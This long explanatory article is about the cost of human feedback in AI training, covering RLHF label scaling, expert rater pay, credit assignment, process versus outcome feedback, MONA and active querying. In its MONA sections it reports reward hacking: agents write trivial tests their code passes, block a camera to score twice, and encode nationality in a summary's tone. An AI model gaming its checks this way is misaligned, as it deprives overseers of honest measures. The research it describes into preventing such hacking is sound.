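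Across the training data, two raters agreed 72 per cent of the time. Taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but the team usually bought one label per pair to cover more pairs. Labels that raters gave with low confidence improved the reward model less than confident ones, but it still did better with them than without them.

The finished dataset had 64,832 comparisons. A model of 1.3 billion parameters trained with it wrote summaries that raters preferred to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. About five percentage points of the advantage came from longer summaries.

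The labels took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, more than twenty times as long as judging a pair of Atari clips. Because of this expense, Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test whether the same effort spent on high-quality demonstrations would have worked as well.

### Assistants that follow instructions

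A chatbot has to handle thousands of tasks besides summarising. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the data used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, who wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels.

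This was little data for the improvement it produced. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which makes it less likely that the model had learned only the tastes of 40 people. The gains over GPT-3 came partly from the demonstrations, so they don't measure the value of the rankings alone.

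Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected separate datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. For the first dataset, they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. For the second, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. A reward model trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, because a reply can be both helpful and harmful, such as one that helps with a bank robbery. Training on a mixture of both datasets fixed this, which no number of helpfulness labels alone would have done.

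The same project updated its models about once a week and sent the new versions back to raters, which clearly improved the results. Raters preferred the final assistant about 57 per cent of the time when comparing it with conversations that professional writers wrote. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because the test was not adversarial and may not represent real use.

### What more labels buy

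Bai and colleagues found that reward-model accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling added about the same amount. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found a gain of about 1.1 percentage points per doubling between 8,000 and 64,000 labels, or a little over three points in total. Another point would have taken some 65,000 more comparisons, as many as the whole project had collected. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points and required no extra labels.

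*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares four public preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and reports that the benefit of more data depends on the dataset. Extra data sometimes lowered the reward model's score on RewardBench, a set of tests that may differ from what the model was trained on.

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues gave the policy more than 200,000 prompts to practise on while the reward model stayed the same. Scores on mathematics and programming rose quickly and then levelled off, although the predicted reward kept climbing. Extra practice prompts need no human judgement, so we can learn little from this about the value of labels. The paper is still often cited for a gloomier view. Asghari and colleagues, for instance, cite it as finding that RLHF gains little even from substantially more preference data, which isn't quite what the experiments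 show. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a similar but more severe result, with performance falling when the researchers used a larger share of their newly collected prompts.

Hou and colleagues found that their reward model improved with more data. They used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, labelled right or wrong, and tested how well the reward model could pick the best of several new solutions. Adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question. For the same total number of solutions, using all the questions with 5 solutions each worked better than using an eighth of them with 40 each. With the number of solutions per question fixed, the reward model improved almost linearly with the number of questions. However, these labels record whether an answer is correct, which is a much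 less noisy signal than a rater's preference. Also, only part of the improvement carried over to policy training, which improved answers much less than using the same reward model to pick the best of many.

In September 2026 a more exact law appeared. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simple picture in which each possible answer has a quality drawn at random from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Someone who knows nothing about the answers gets an average one. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so at best they identify the highest of 2M random draws, and the highest of n draws exceeds the average by no more than about σ√(2 log n). This gives an upper limit on the improvement:

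gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. If K is small, extra labels are wasted because the policy can't move far enough from the starting model to use them. If K is large, the number of labels limits the gain, which grows very slowly, like √(log M). Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent, from 2.53 to 3.55.

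The experimental results fit the formula closely. Reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the choices of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which stood in for the human raters. For the smallest model, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best result reached, while a linear function of M explained 57 per cent. The trend held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

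The exact formula is uncertain for three reasons. A plain logarithm fits the smallest model almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and slightly better with noisy labels. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, apart from the crude allowance in p, but a reward model is meant to generalise to answers nobody has judged. Finally, Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest a thousand. Some of the gain may therefore come from the variety of prompts, as it did for Hou and colleagues. Still, the slow growth agrees with what Stiennon and Bai found with real raters, and it seems safe to expect that each further step of improvement will need several times as many labels as the last if the method stays the same.

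Changing the method can reduce the number of labels needed. Asghari and colleagues, also using a simulated rater, chose and used labels better, and with fewer than 20,000 they matched a conventional run that used 200,000.

### What expert judgement costs now

Developers increasingly need raters who can tell whether a legal argument or a diagnosis is right. Hornstein and Weinberg report in The Information (*Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*) that AI companies are paying for lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade their models' answers. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, had annualised revenue of nearly $1 billion from AI training work, up from $550 million. That figure covers all its work of this kind, so it can't be used to calculate the price of a label.

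Advertised pay gives a rough idea of what an hour of expert work costs, though it may differ from what people actually earn. Mercor's *Medical Expert* listing offers physicians $130 to $180 an hour to help develop and evaluate medical AI for a leading laboratory, and its *Expert Model Trainer* listing offers $50 to $140 to specialists in a range of fields. The market-research firm Sacra puts average expert pay on Mercor above $85 an hour and says that contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of what customers spend. On those figures, an average hour costs the customer at least $120.

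If a physician needs ten minutes to compare two answers to a medical question, one comparison would cost $22 to $30 in pay alone at the advertised rates. That is three to four thousand times the 0.7 cents a comparison cost in 2017. Five thousand comparisons, the number in the old Atari estimate, would cost between $108,000 and $150,000. Halving the number of labels would save at least $54,000, compared with $18 in 2017.

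## How can a distant goal be judged today?

Paying more for expert judges doesn't make the results of a research plan arrive sooner. A company that enters a new market may also wait years to learn whether it made money, and it never learns what would have happened if it had stayed out. Agents built on language models have a milder version of this problem. An agent may search the web and write code for hours, taking hundreds of actions, before it produces anything to check.

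### Which step deserves the credit?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later result. The simplest method treats every action in a successful run as good and every action in a failed run as bad. Training then makes the agent less likely to repeat a good decision if the run failed for another reason, and more likely to repeat a mistake if the run succeeded anyway.

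These errors average out over many runs, but longer tasks need more runs. Suppose a run contains 100 independent decisions, each of which adds a point to the final result or takes one away, and the agent sees only the total. Making one decision well instead of badly raises the total by 2 points, but the other 99 decisions make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 10. The agent needs about 400 runs before its estimate of that decision's effect is twice the standard error. With 1,000 decisions per run, it needs about 4,000. Someone who could judge the decision directly would need to see it only once.

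*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running language-model agents, also reports that a single final reward gives a sparser and noisier signal per step as tasks get longer. Several methods from 2026 try to divide that reward more sensibly among the steps. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent cites its own critical turns when it summarises its progress, and training compares the cited turns across successful and failed attempts at the same task. *RELACE* (2026) compares how likely each action looks with and without knowledge of how the run ended. Its scores measure how relevant an action was to the outcome, but don't show that the action caused it. The gains so far are useful but modest. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), for example, reports success rates up to 4.1 percentage points higher.

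*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) points out that work of this kind mainly redistributes an external reward. Somebody still has to wait for the outcome, so these methods can't help with a research plan that takes ten years to show results.

### Outcome, process and approval

An agent that runs a scientific project can be trained with outcome feedback, which rewards it for the final result. Training then favours any actions that lead to a high score, whether or not anyone understands them. The agent can discover strategies that no person would have suggested, but it can also use early steps to corrupt the later evaluation, for instance by choosing a benchmark that its method is bound to pass.

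With process feedback, a judge scores each step, for example by checking whether an experiment has a proper control group. Training favours steps that look sound to the judge, but the judge may miss a subtle error, and a series of sound steps can still fail to reach the goal. Training also usually adds up the scores from all the steps, so the agent can still gain by taking an early step that makes it easier to score well on later ones.

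With approval, the judge immediately estimates how much an action improves the prospects of the whole project, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, ignoring any scores it might receive later. TAMER, the Tetris learner from 2009, chose its moves this way. Raters can judge future prospects, as they did in the 2017 experiments when they favoured progress towards passing a car in Enduro. Training then favours whatever the judge expects to work, so the agent misses good ideas that the judge can't appreciate and learns bad ones that the judge finds promising.

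### Steps against final answers in mathematics

Researchers can compare outcome and process feedback directly in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer and people can check the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school word problems. The outcome version started with five worked examples and then learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. The process version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

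The outcome and process versions got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5 and 22.3 per cent respectively. The outcome version needed at most four tokens of human-supplied answer per question, while the process version needed hundreds. But among solutions that reached the right answer, 19.8 per cent of the outcome version's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4 per cent of the process version's. One such solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" before correctly concluding that a man uses 12 face masks every two days.

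The researchers also trained two reward models. One learned from 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake, which gave 9,856 labelled steps. The other learned only from whether each solution's final answer was right. When a reward model chose among 96 solutions from the process version, the share with a wrong step fell from 11.4 to 3.5 per cent if the model had learned from step labels, and to 4.4 per cent if it had learned from final-answer labels.

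Final-answer labels worked surprisingly well. The reward model trained on them agreed with the annotators' step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with final-answer labels only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold outside mathematics. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but manipulating a user may raise the user's reported satisfaction. The error rates for steps are also noisy. The 19.8 per cent rate falls to 7.9 per cent if two annotators must agree on an error, and rises to 31.7 per cent if one is enough.

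OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 step labels for solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Their step-trained reward model picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of a sample of test problems, and this time process feedback was clearly better on final answers too. According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the step-trained model's advantage grew as the reward models had more solutions to choose from. More candidates include more wrong solutions that a reward model might rate too highly, which suggests that the step-trained model was less prone to this error. However, choosing among finished solutions is an easier test than training a policy, which can learn to produce whatever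 the reward model overrates.

Developers have since moved towards rewarding outcomes wherever a program can check them. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, learn largely from whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. One reason, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), is that a learned judge of steps brings back the opportunities for gaming that a programmed check of the answer had removed. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on such judges can exploit the judges' flaws without reasoning any better. The change fits Uesato and colleagues' 2022 proposal to use outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise.

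Research plans and business decisions have no such measure. Even when an agent's task ends in clear success or failure, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers estimate the action's quality from how runs turn out. A judge of individual steps built this way predicts outcomes, so it inherits any flaw in how people measure them.

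### Looking one step ahead with a far-sighted judge

Scoring each step doesn't stop an agent from preparing a trick, as long as training still rewards early steps for what happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, from Google DeepMind, remove that link. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent in situation s chooses the action a that maximises

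r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are now the rewards at later steps. A MONA agent maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only because the overseer approved of each step.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes two or more steps that together earn a high reward but would not separately. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence anything after the current step. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

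One of their experiments models an agent that helps to set the test for its own work. The agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem and writes ten test cases. A second language model rates whether the test cases are valid and correct, but is not told to check that they cover the problem. The agent then writes a program, and its reward depends on how many of its own test cases the program passes. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer at first, so that training had something to improve.

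The rating of the tests counts for a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose thorough tests get a rating of 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the agent's program passes half of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the total reward, which is 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59 for thorough tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA uses the same ratings but trains the test-writing step on them alone, at 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests.

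The experiment's results matched what this arithmetic suggests. Over ten runs, ordinary training taught the agent to write tests that were correct but too simple, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.

This result depends on the rater having at least a slight preference for thorough tests. If trivial tests had received the same rating, training with MONA would not have discouraged them. David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, said in a podcast interview that the rater probably had this preference, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone (*David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan, 2025). He considers the preference realistic because a person who couldn't fully assess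 the tests would still find trivial ones odd. MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step. The agent could write a program that listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers had to discourage this with a penalty for long programs.

MONA's effect on performance depends on whether the measured reward is right. In the programming test it was wrong, so ignoring part of it helped. In Go, the reward for winning is exactly right, and a MONA agent would probably miss some excellent moves. The standard example of such a move is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first thought was a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and preferred to monitor those more closely. They developed MONA for systems whose tricks people might no longer detect.

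Chatbot training already resembles MONA, because raters usually judge one response at a time. For an agent, Lindner suggests, for example, judging its approach after an hour instead of its result after a day. A longer interval gives the agent more opportunity to find good strategies, but also to do harm that the overseer can't detect or reverse.

The follow-up *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from a less reliable source, using a small grid world from the original paper. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. In the original team's data, agents given ordinary training did this in 91.5 per cent of episodes. Agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never did, and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

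Heath replaced the perfect approval with the predictions of simple classifiers. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it did what was intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to cheat at it, so the experiment can't show whether learned approval would still prevent the trick in a competent agent.

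### Does the overseer's foresight limit the agent?

The main objection to approval is that an agent can't learn a good action if its overseer can't see beforehand why it is good. Steven Byrnes makes this argument in detail in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*. Suppose an AI system is designing an aircraft and proposes to ask a supplier at what temperature it tempers its bolts. That might be the right question, but an overseer who hasn't followed the project can't tell it from a thousand similar but useless ones. To judge it well, the overseer might have to redo much of the work.

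Byrnes sees a further difficulty with actions meant to gather information. If the system asks to buy a copy of a $225 safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, the overseer can't tell whether it is unsure. Training then favours requests that look informative to the overseer, which may not be the ones the system needs. Byrnes suspects that such a system could achieve little that matters, but adds that the argument is based on a particular design of future AI and may not apply to language models.

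Part of the answer is that judging takes less skill than doing. Lindner finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to think of one. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect from there, so that at every step the agent chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over immediately afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the agent's total expected reward is then at least as high as the expert's, and can be higher. The overseer's judgement still limits the agent, but that limit can be well above the overseer's own performance.

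Filan doubts that even move 37 is out of reach for a program trained on human judgement, since Lee Sedol and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. Some new opening moves that Go programs found looked bad at first but made sense after players had followed them for about ten moves. Filan proposed testing this directly by training a Go program on a strong amateur's evaluations and measuring how far it surpasses that player.

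An overseer with more information can approve of more good actions. A team of experts could debate an unusual proposal, the agent could explain its reasons, or other AI systems could help examine the plan. These methods add time and effort to each judgement, and an agent that explains its reasons has another chance to mislead the overseer. But they address much of Byrnes's objection about missing context, because the overseer can learn more as the project proceeds.

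Better forecasts can also bring back the tricks that MONA was meant to prevent. In another of the original experiments, an agent summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from its summary. In the artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. When a rater gave approval after only reading the summary, the agent's decisions did not depend on nationality. The researchers then based approval on whether a fixed copy of the decision-maker reached the right decision from the summary, and the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

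A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders foresaw a high score and didn't care how the agent would get it. The danger arises when an overseer foresees the payoff of a trick without understanding how the trick works. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff has no reason to reward the trick, and one who understands it can reject it. Lindner thinks that foresight without understanding is unlikely when a person imagines how a plan would unfold, and more likely with a prediction market. An overseer therefore needs both a forecast that a plan will succeed and information about how it would do so.

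## Which behaviour should people be asked to judge?

Overseers can judge only a few plans if they have to forecast where each one will lead and understand how it would get there, so someone has to choose which plans they see. The simplest method is to choose at random. Active querying instead uses what the reward model has learned so far to choose the next question, and aims to make each label more informative.

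### What a label can teach

Suppose that in every comparison so far, the rater chose a long, accurate answer over a short, wrong one. A reward model that scores answers by accuracy and one that scores them by length fit these labels equally well. For another pair of the same kind, both models give the long, accurate answer a 90 per cent chance of being chosen, so the rater's choice can't show which model is right.

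The rater could instead compare a short, accurate answer with a long, wrong one. Under the accuracy model, the rater has a 90 per cent chance of picking the short answer. Under the length model, the chance is 10 per cent. If the two models were equally plausible before and the rater picks the short answer, the accuracy model becomes nine times as plausible as the length model. This label costs the same as the previous one, which didn't help distinguish the two models.

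A new label can reduce epistemic uncertainty about the reward function, which arises when several reward functions fit the existing labels and nobody knows which is right. Rater noise is a separate source of uncertainty. If two answers are equally good, a rater may choose either, so even a perfect reward model can only give each answer a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. More labels can establish how often people choose each answer, but they can't make the next choice predictable.

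This noise can be large. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used a simulated rater fitted to real human choices. When it labelled the same pair twice, the labels matched only about 62 per cent of the time, roughly what would happen if it chose the better answer three times out of four. They interpret this mainly as disagreement between people, because one person would probably not change their mind that often.

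A rule for choosing pairs wastes labels if it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of doubt. Entropy sampling, for example, chooses the pair for which the models' average prediction is closest to 50 per cent. The average is 50 per cent for the short, accurate answer and the long, wrong one, because the models disagree. It is also 50 per cent for two equally good answers when both models predict a coin flip. Entropy sampling treats these pairs as equally useful, although labelling the second pair would not help show which model is right.

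### Rules for choosing a pair

Better rules for choosing what people judge need several reward models that fit the existing labels but can disagree on unlabelled behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* used an ensemble of three. It sampled a large number of clip pairs, had each model predict which clip the rater would prefer, and sent the rater the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This takes little extra computation once the ensemble is trained, but each additional model is another network to train.

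Disagreement between models can be misleading if each model only votes for one clip, which is how *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes the rule. If one model gives the first clip a 49 per cent chance of being preferred and another gives it 51 per cent, their votes count as a complete disagreement even though their predictions are almost the same.

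Expected information gain avoids this by subtracting the noise:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a prediction, which measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 when the outcome is certain to 1 for a coin flip. The first term is the total uncertainty about what the rater will choose, and the second is the part that would remain if we knew which reward model was right.

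For the short, accurate answer and the long, wrong one, the models' average prediction is 50 per cent, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. For the two equally good answers, both entropies are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The gain is also zero for the pair on which both models predict 90 per cent.

Information gain also depends on how reliable the label will be. Suppose two models put the chance that the rater prefers the first option at 30 and 70 per cent for one pair, and at 5 and 45 per cent for another. The predictions differ by 40 points in both cases, but the expected gains are 0.12 and 0.17 bits. The second pair is better to ask about because the rater's choice is less noisy on average.

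The formula takes little computation, but obtaining a good sample of plausible reward models takes much more. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways to obtain one, including an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Their method tracks uncertainty along only 200 directions in the network's parameter space and updates its estimate using only the newest label. It ran about five times as fast as the ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as the slowest method. However, its reward models had only two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of a language model.

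Information gain treats all knowledge about the reward as equally valuable, so it may use labels to find out exactly how bad a bad answer is. That is of little use to a policy that should never write that answer. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on answers that could be the best. It draws one reward model at random from the plausible ones and picks the candidate answer that model scores highest. It then draws another reward model and picks a second answer the same way. If the two answers are the same, it redraws the second model until they differ, and after a set number of failed attempts it picks the second answer at random.

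For example, suppose there are 100 candidate answers and ten plausible reward models. Six models score answer A highest, three score B highest and one scores C highest. About 71 per cent of the questions will compare A with B, and almost none will involve the other 97 answers. This takes little computation because each draw requires only one reward model to score the candidates.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested these ideas on written answers. Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and four rules each picked two for the simulated rater to compare. The baseline rule picked at random. The second used a single reward model and favoured answers with high predicted reward. The other two, infomax and double Thompson sampling, used an ensemble of ten small output networks on top of the same language model. Infomax picked the pair whose predicted choice probability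 varied most across the ensemble.

Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 random comparisons with about a tenth as many labels. The rule with a single reward model did much worse, which shows that tracking uncertainty helps. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting answers that were already unlikely to be the best.

For one pair of answers to the same prompt, the simulated rater preferred the first 57.5 per cent of the time. After 40,000 labels, the system with a single reward model still ranked the second answer higher. The system that used double Thompson sampling also ranked them wrongly at times, but its range of uncertainty always included the correct order, and it eventually ranked them correctly.

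These results concern only the reward model, because the researchers never used it to train the language model. At test time, Gemini Nano generated another 100 answers and the reward model picked one.

### Fewer than 20,000 labels against 200,000

Asghari and colleagues added policy training. They started with a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model that had already been trained on example answers. For training they had 200,000 different prompts on topics such as writing, coding and science, with one comparison per prompt. The rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback.

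The researchers compared four algorithms:

- Offline training collects all the comparisons on answers from the starting model, then fits a reward model, then trains the policy.
- Periodic training stops after every 25,600 labels, trains a new reward model and policy on everything collected so far, and uses the new policy to write the next answers.
- Online training updates both networks after every 64 labels. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them chosen at random.
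- Information-directed exploration also updates after every 64 labels, but picks the most informative of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 answers.

The last algorithm finds that pair with an epistemic neural network, which takes as an extra input a number that selects one of 100 versions of the reward model. All versions share the same large language model and differ only in a small network at the end, which is the sum of a part that learns and a random part that never changes. The learning parts can compensate for the random ones where labels are plentiful, so the versions disagree mainly where labels are scarce. The algorithm picks the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across the 100 versions, as measured by variance. The small networks add well under 5 per cent to the number of parameters, far less than 100 separate reward models would, but the policy still has to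 generate 16 answers for every label.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to say whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so a rater's choice between them reveals at most a preference about wording. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", because choosing between them shows how to read the comment.

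Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training with 200,000. If physicians were paid $22 per comparison, using 180,000 fewer labels would save about $4 million.

Choosing better questions accounts for only part of this saving. Periodic and online training did much better than offline training even when the answers to compare were chosen at random. Both gain from asking for judgements of the policy's latest answers.

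Online training also needed a small change to the policy update, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge. For an answer Y and an alternative Y′, the update raises or lowers the probability of Y in proportion to

p − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's probability that the rater prefers Y to Y′, and ε is the nudge, a small positive number. Each pair goes through the update in both orders. If p is 0.7 and there is no nudge, the better answer gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With a nudge of 0.05, for illustration, they get +0.25 and −0.15.

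Without the nudge, performance rose and then collapsed. The researchers could avoid the collapse by keeping an earlier version of the policy or by training more slowly, but both gave worse results than the nudge. They don't explain why the nudge works. One possible reason is that lowering an answer's probability raises the probability of other answers, some of them worse, as can happen in direct preference optimisation. The nudge makes the updates that raise an answer's probability stronger than those that lower it.

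The last two algorithms both update online and use the nudge, so the difference between them shows the value of choosing questions. The paper's graphs show a large improvement from this as well, but the tenfold figure compares the full method with offline training. A developer who already collects fresh comparisons throughout training should expect a smaller saving.

The paper's other headline figure is a projection. Asghari and colleagues expect their algorithm with a million labels to match offline training with a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. They fitted each algorithm's results with the curve

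w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where w is the share of comparisons won against the starting model, n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. The experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the billion is 5,000 times further than any of them went. The formula also assumes that both algorithms approach a win rate of 100 per cent. If either levels off below that, the projection fails.

Even the tenfold result depends on the simulation, and a test with human raters could give a different number. The simulated rater never gets tired or misreads an answer, and its choices follow the formula that the reward model assumes. It also judged the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit the rater's quirks would have scored well.

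### When choosing does not help

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) tested its disagreement rule against choosing questions at random. Each robot task was run five times with 700 labels per run, and each Atari game three times with 5,500. In some tasks, the disagreement rule made performance worse. The paper called the rule "a crude approximation" and suggested choosing questions by the expected value of the information they would provide.

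Rater noise can't explain this failure, because the test used error-free synthetic labels. One plausible cause is the small ensemble. Three reward models trained on overlapping data can easily make the same mistake, which then produces no disagreement. Another plausible cause is that reward models tend to disagree most about unusual behaviour. If the agent is about to abandon that behaviour anyway, labels for it are wasted, and fewer remain for the situations the agent often meets. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

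Zhou and Biyik's results suggest that the rule for choosing comparisons matters. Zhou and Biyik gave each method only 60 comparisons on each of 12 simulated control tasks, with noisy labels computed from the true reward. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five ways of representing uncertainty. Disagreement and entropy each did worse than random choice with at least one of the five.

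Better reward models did not necessarily produce better policies, either. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the actively trained reward models led to similar performance, equal to or slightly below that of policies trained on the true reward. A more accurate reward does not improve the policy if a rough one is already enough for the task. None of the methods predicted labels from a crowd of human annotators well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences in the annotators' preferences. Their method assumes a single annotator, so it can treat a difference between two people's preferences as uncertainty about one reward.

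Differences in the set of candidates may also explain why infomax fell behind in 2024 while almost the same rule worked well in 2026. In 2024, every candidate came from a fixed language model, so poor answers kept appearing and infomax could keep selecting them for judgement. In 2026, the policy generated the candidates and improved throughout, so bad answers became rarer and more of the available information concerned good ones. The 2026 experiments did not include double Thompson sampling, so they can't show whether it would have done better still.

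Human raters add a risk that these simulations can't show. Reward models may disagree about a pair because it is hard to judge, as with the short clips of Qbert that confused raters in 2017. Active querying would then collect many labels where people are most likely to be wrong, and the algorithm would treat a consistent mistake as useful information.

### What theory guarantees

A label-complexity bound is a number of labels that is enough to reach a given standard. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) use the standard that the reward model must, with high probability, pick the better answer in every pair from a fixed collection.

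Many earlier methods ask about the pair whose reward gap has the widest margin of error. Zhao and Jun point out that a wide margin doesn't matter if the sign of the gap is already clear. Their simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the highest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|

A gap of 3 ± 2 scores −1 because the whole range is above zero, so the better answer is already known. A gap of 0.2 ± 0.5 scores 0.3, so it comes first even though its margin is narrower.

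Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than a rule that uses only the margin of error. Suppose there are d pairs, a label on one gives no information about the others, and every reward gap is 1 except for a single gap of ε. The margin-of-error rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps requesting labels for every pair until the hardest one is settled. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

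They also give a more elaborate algorithm with a bound that adapts to the difficulty of the particular problem. The bound's leading term is within a constant factor of the minimum that any method needs, but the constant grows quickly with the largest reward gap. It is about 19 for a gap of 5 and about 2,750 for a gap of 10.

The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that no two answers in a pair are exactly equal. A more basic limitation is that ranking every pair correctly means spending most of the labels on near-ties, even though a policy that writes the worse of two answers whose rewards differ by 0.1 loses only 0.1 in reward. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it.

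Other work analyses the policy directly by bounding its regret, which is the total reward it loses over T rounds compared with the best policy. Many algorithms in this area rely on optimism, which means treating an uncertain option as if it were good until they have tried it. This works when trying an option reveals its reward, but a comparison reveals only the difference between two rewards. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how optimism can fail in this setting.

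Their example has three possible answers: A, with a reward of 1, and B and C, each with a reward of 0. An existing optimistic algorithm measures the uncertainty in each answer's advantage over a fixed reference policy that mostly writes A. If A has not yet been compared with another answer, the advantages of B and C are very uncertain, so the policy being trained writes B and C. The rater then compares B with C, which gives no information about how either compares with A, so the policy keeps writing them.

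Li and Yan proved that the policy has at least a 16 per cent chance of remaining at least half a point below the best one for exp(r/β)/2 rounds. Here r is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If r is 1, that is about 11,000 rounds when β is 0.1 and over 240 million when β is 0.05.

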